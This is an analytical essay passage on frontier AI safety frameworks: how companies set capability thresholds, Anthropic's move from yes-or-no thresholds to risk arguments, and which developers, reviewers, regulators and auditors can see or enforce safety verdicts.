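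Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers in their thresholds. OpenAI was an exception with its threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The Berkeley group's survey includes another exception, the small developer Magic. One of Magic's cyber conditions is that a model cuts the cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold for a malicious expert. No company in the review set a figure for its safeguards, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity either. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a company thinks a missed crossing is twice as bad as unneeded safeguards or a thousand times as bad.

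The grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company can score lower than a careless one if its document is vaguer. The review covers a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the third. SaferAI, which carried out the review, had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

### Anthropic's move from yes-or-no thresholds to risk arguments

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Its system cards therefore discussed whether each test could show that a model had or had not crossed a threshold. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, still requires the company to address whether a model has crossed its thresholds. But it gives more weight to an overall argument about risk, which takes safeguards into account and appears in regular risk reports.

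The April card for Mythos Preview, the first under the new version, shows two problems with yes-or-no answers. The model had saturated many of the tests with the most objective scoring, which left evidence that Anthropic calls "inherently subjective", such as noisy trends and reports from staff who had used the model. The CB-2 threshold of the time was also worded too broadly. Read literally, it covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since all of them give skilled people "significant help" by making them more productive. Anthropic took the threshold to mean something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and so judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

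There is a good case for the change. A risk argument can account for safeguards, access and attackers as well as a model's ability. It also avoids a sharp cutoff, where a tiny improvement in a model has large consequences or a company spends weeks arguing over which side of the line the model is on. Once a model is clearly past a threshold, reporting that each successor has also crossed it doesn't show whether the danger is growing.

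Tests fixed in advance, however, commit a company before it knows the results, whereas it writes a risk argument after it has seen them. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies which biology results would show a crossing. The policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not risen significantly, and Anthropic decides what is compelling. The verdict "low" has no number attached, so a reader can't tell whether it means the same thing from one report to the next. Nathan Calvin complains that version 3 also dropped the promise to stop, and a company has less reason to get its argument right if the argument can't lead to a pause.

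The change made the evidence easier to interpret, but it also made it harder to hold the company to account. Anthropic could restore much of the lost accountability with two steps. Before testing a model, it would name a few results that would oblige it to show its full argument to an outside reviewer. It would also publish the probabilities behind words like "low".

### What each judge can see and compel

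| Judge | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including unreleased models | Delays, limits and tests inside the company |
| Invited reviewers, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Nothing |
| The UK's AISI | Models that developers share, often before release | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | The framework a developer publishes | Compliance with that framework |
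| The EU AI Office | Frameworks from developers that sign the code of practice | Duties under the AI Act |

Developers know the most about their models and also have the most at stake. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Most companies describe less structure than this. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

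A developer's commercial interest can bias its verdict in either direction. Calling a model dangerously powerful is good advertising, as Bruce Schneier complained about Mythos, but crossing a threshold can also bring expensive duties. It helps to ask what burdens a verdict placed on the company. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra brought stricter internal rules, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity. A "not crossed" verdict that spares a company an expensive duty needs the closest checking.

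Invited reviewers can do some of that checking. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give them access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when a review happens, what it covers and what is published. In METR's autumn study of Anthropic, for example, the company decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Reviewers may also want a company to invite them back. They can still say that its evidence is inadequate, as METR did in May, but they can't demand a document or delay a release.

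AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, and it can call on specialist agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. But it relies on companies to provide their models, and it usually learns more about what a model can do than about how the company reached its verdict. AISI could warn ministers and the public if it found that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer disagreed, but the developer could still release the model.

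The law gives officials more leverage, mostly over what developers document and report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law treats as catastrophic. It is also unclear what counts as a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks but not for writing weak ones, they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to disclose their frameworks and report serious safety incidents.

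In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which obliges them to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The 2024 Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, are voluntary. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to require companies to undergo audits against a shared minimum standard and punish those that fell short.

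Independent auditors could fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest, which was the best anyone had achieved when they wrote in January, relies heavily on information from the company. At the next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more private information and examine the whole company rather than one model. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. Until the top level is feasible, a clean audit can't rule out that a developer has hidden evidence of its model crossing a threshold.

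Brundage and colleagues also want to change how auditors are paid, since a firm that depends on a client's fees may be lenient with that client. They propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body to supervise AI auditors, like the one for financial auditors in the United States. Some of them work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits, but the problems they describe are well known in accounting.

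Audits of AI also go out of date much faster than audits of accounts. A change to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so an audit would have to specify which changes invalidate it. Auditors can also only check a verdict against the standard they are given. If a developer has never said how likely a crossing must be before it acts, an auditor can confirm that it followed its procedure but not that it acts at the right probability.
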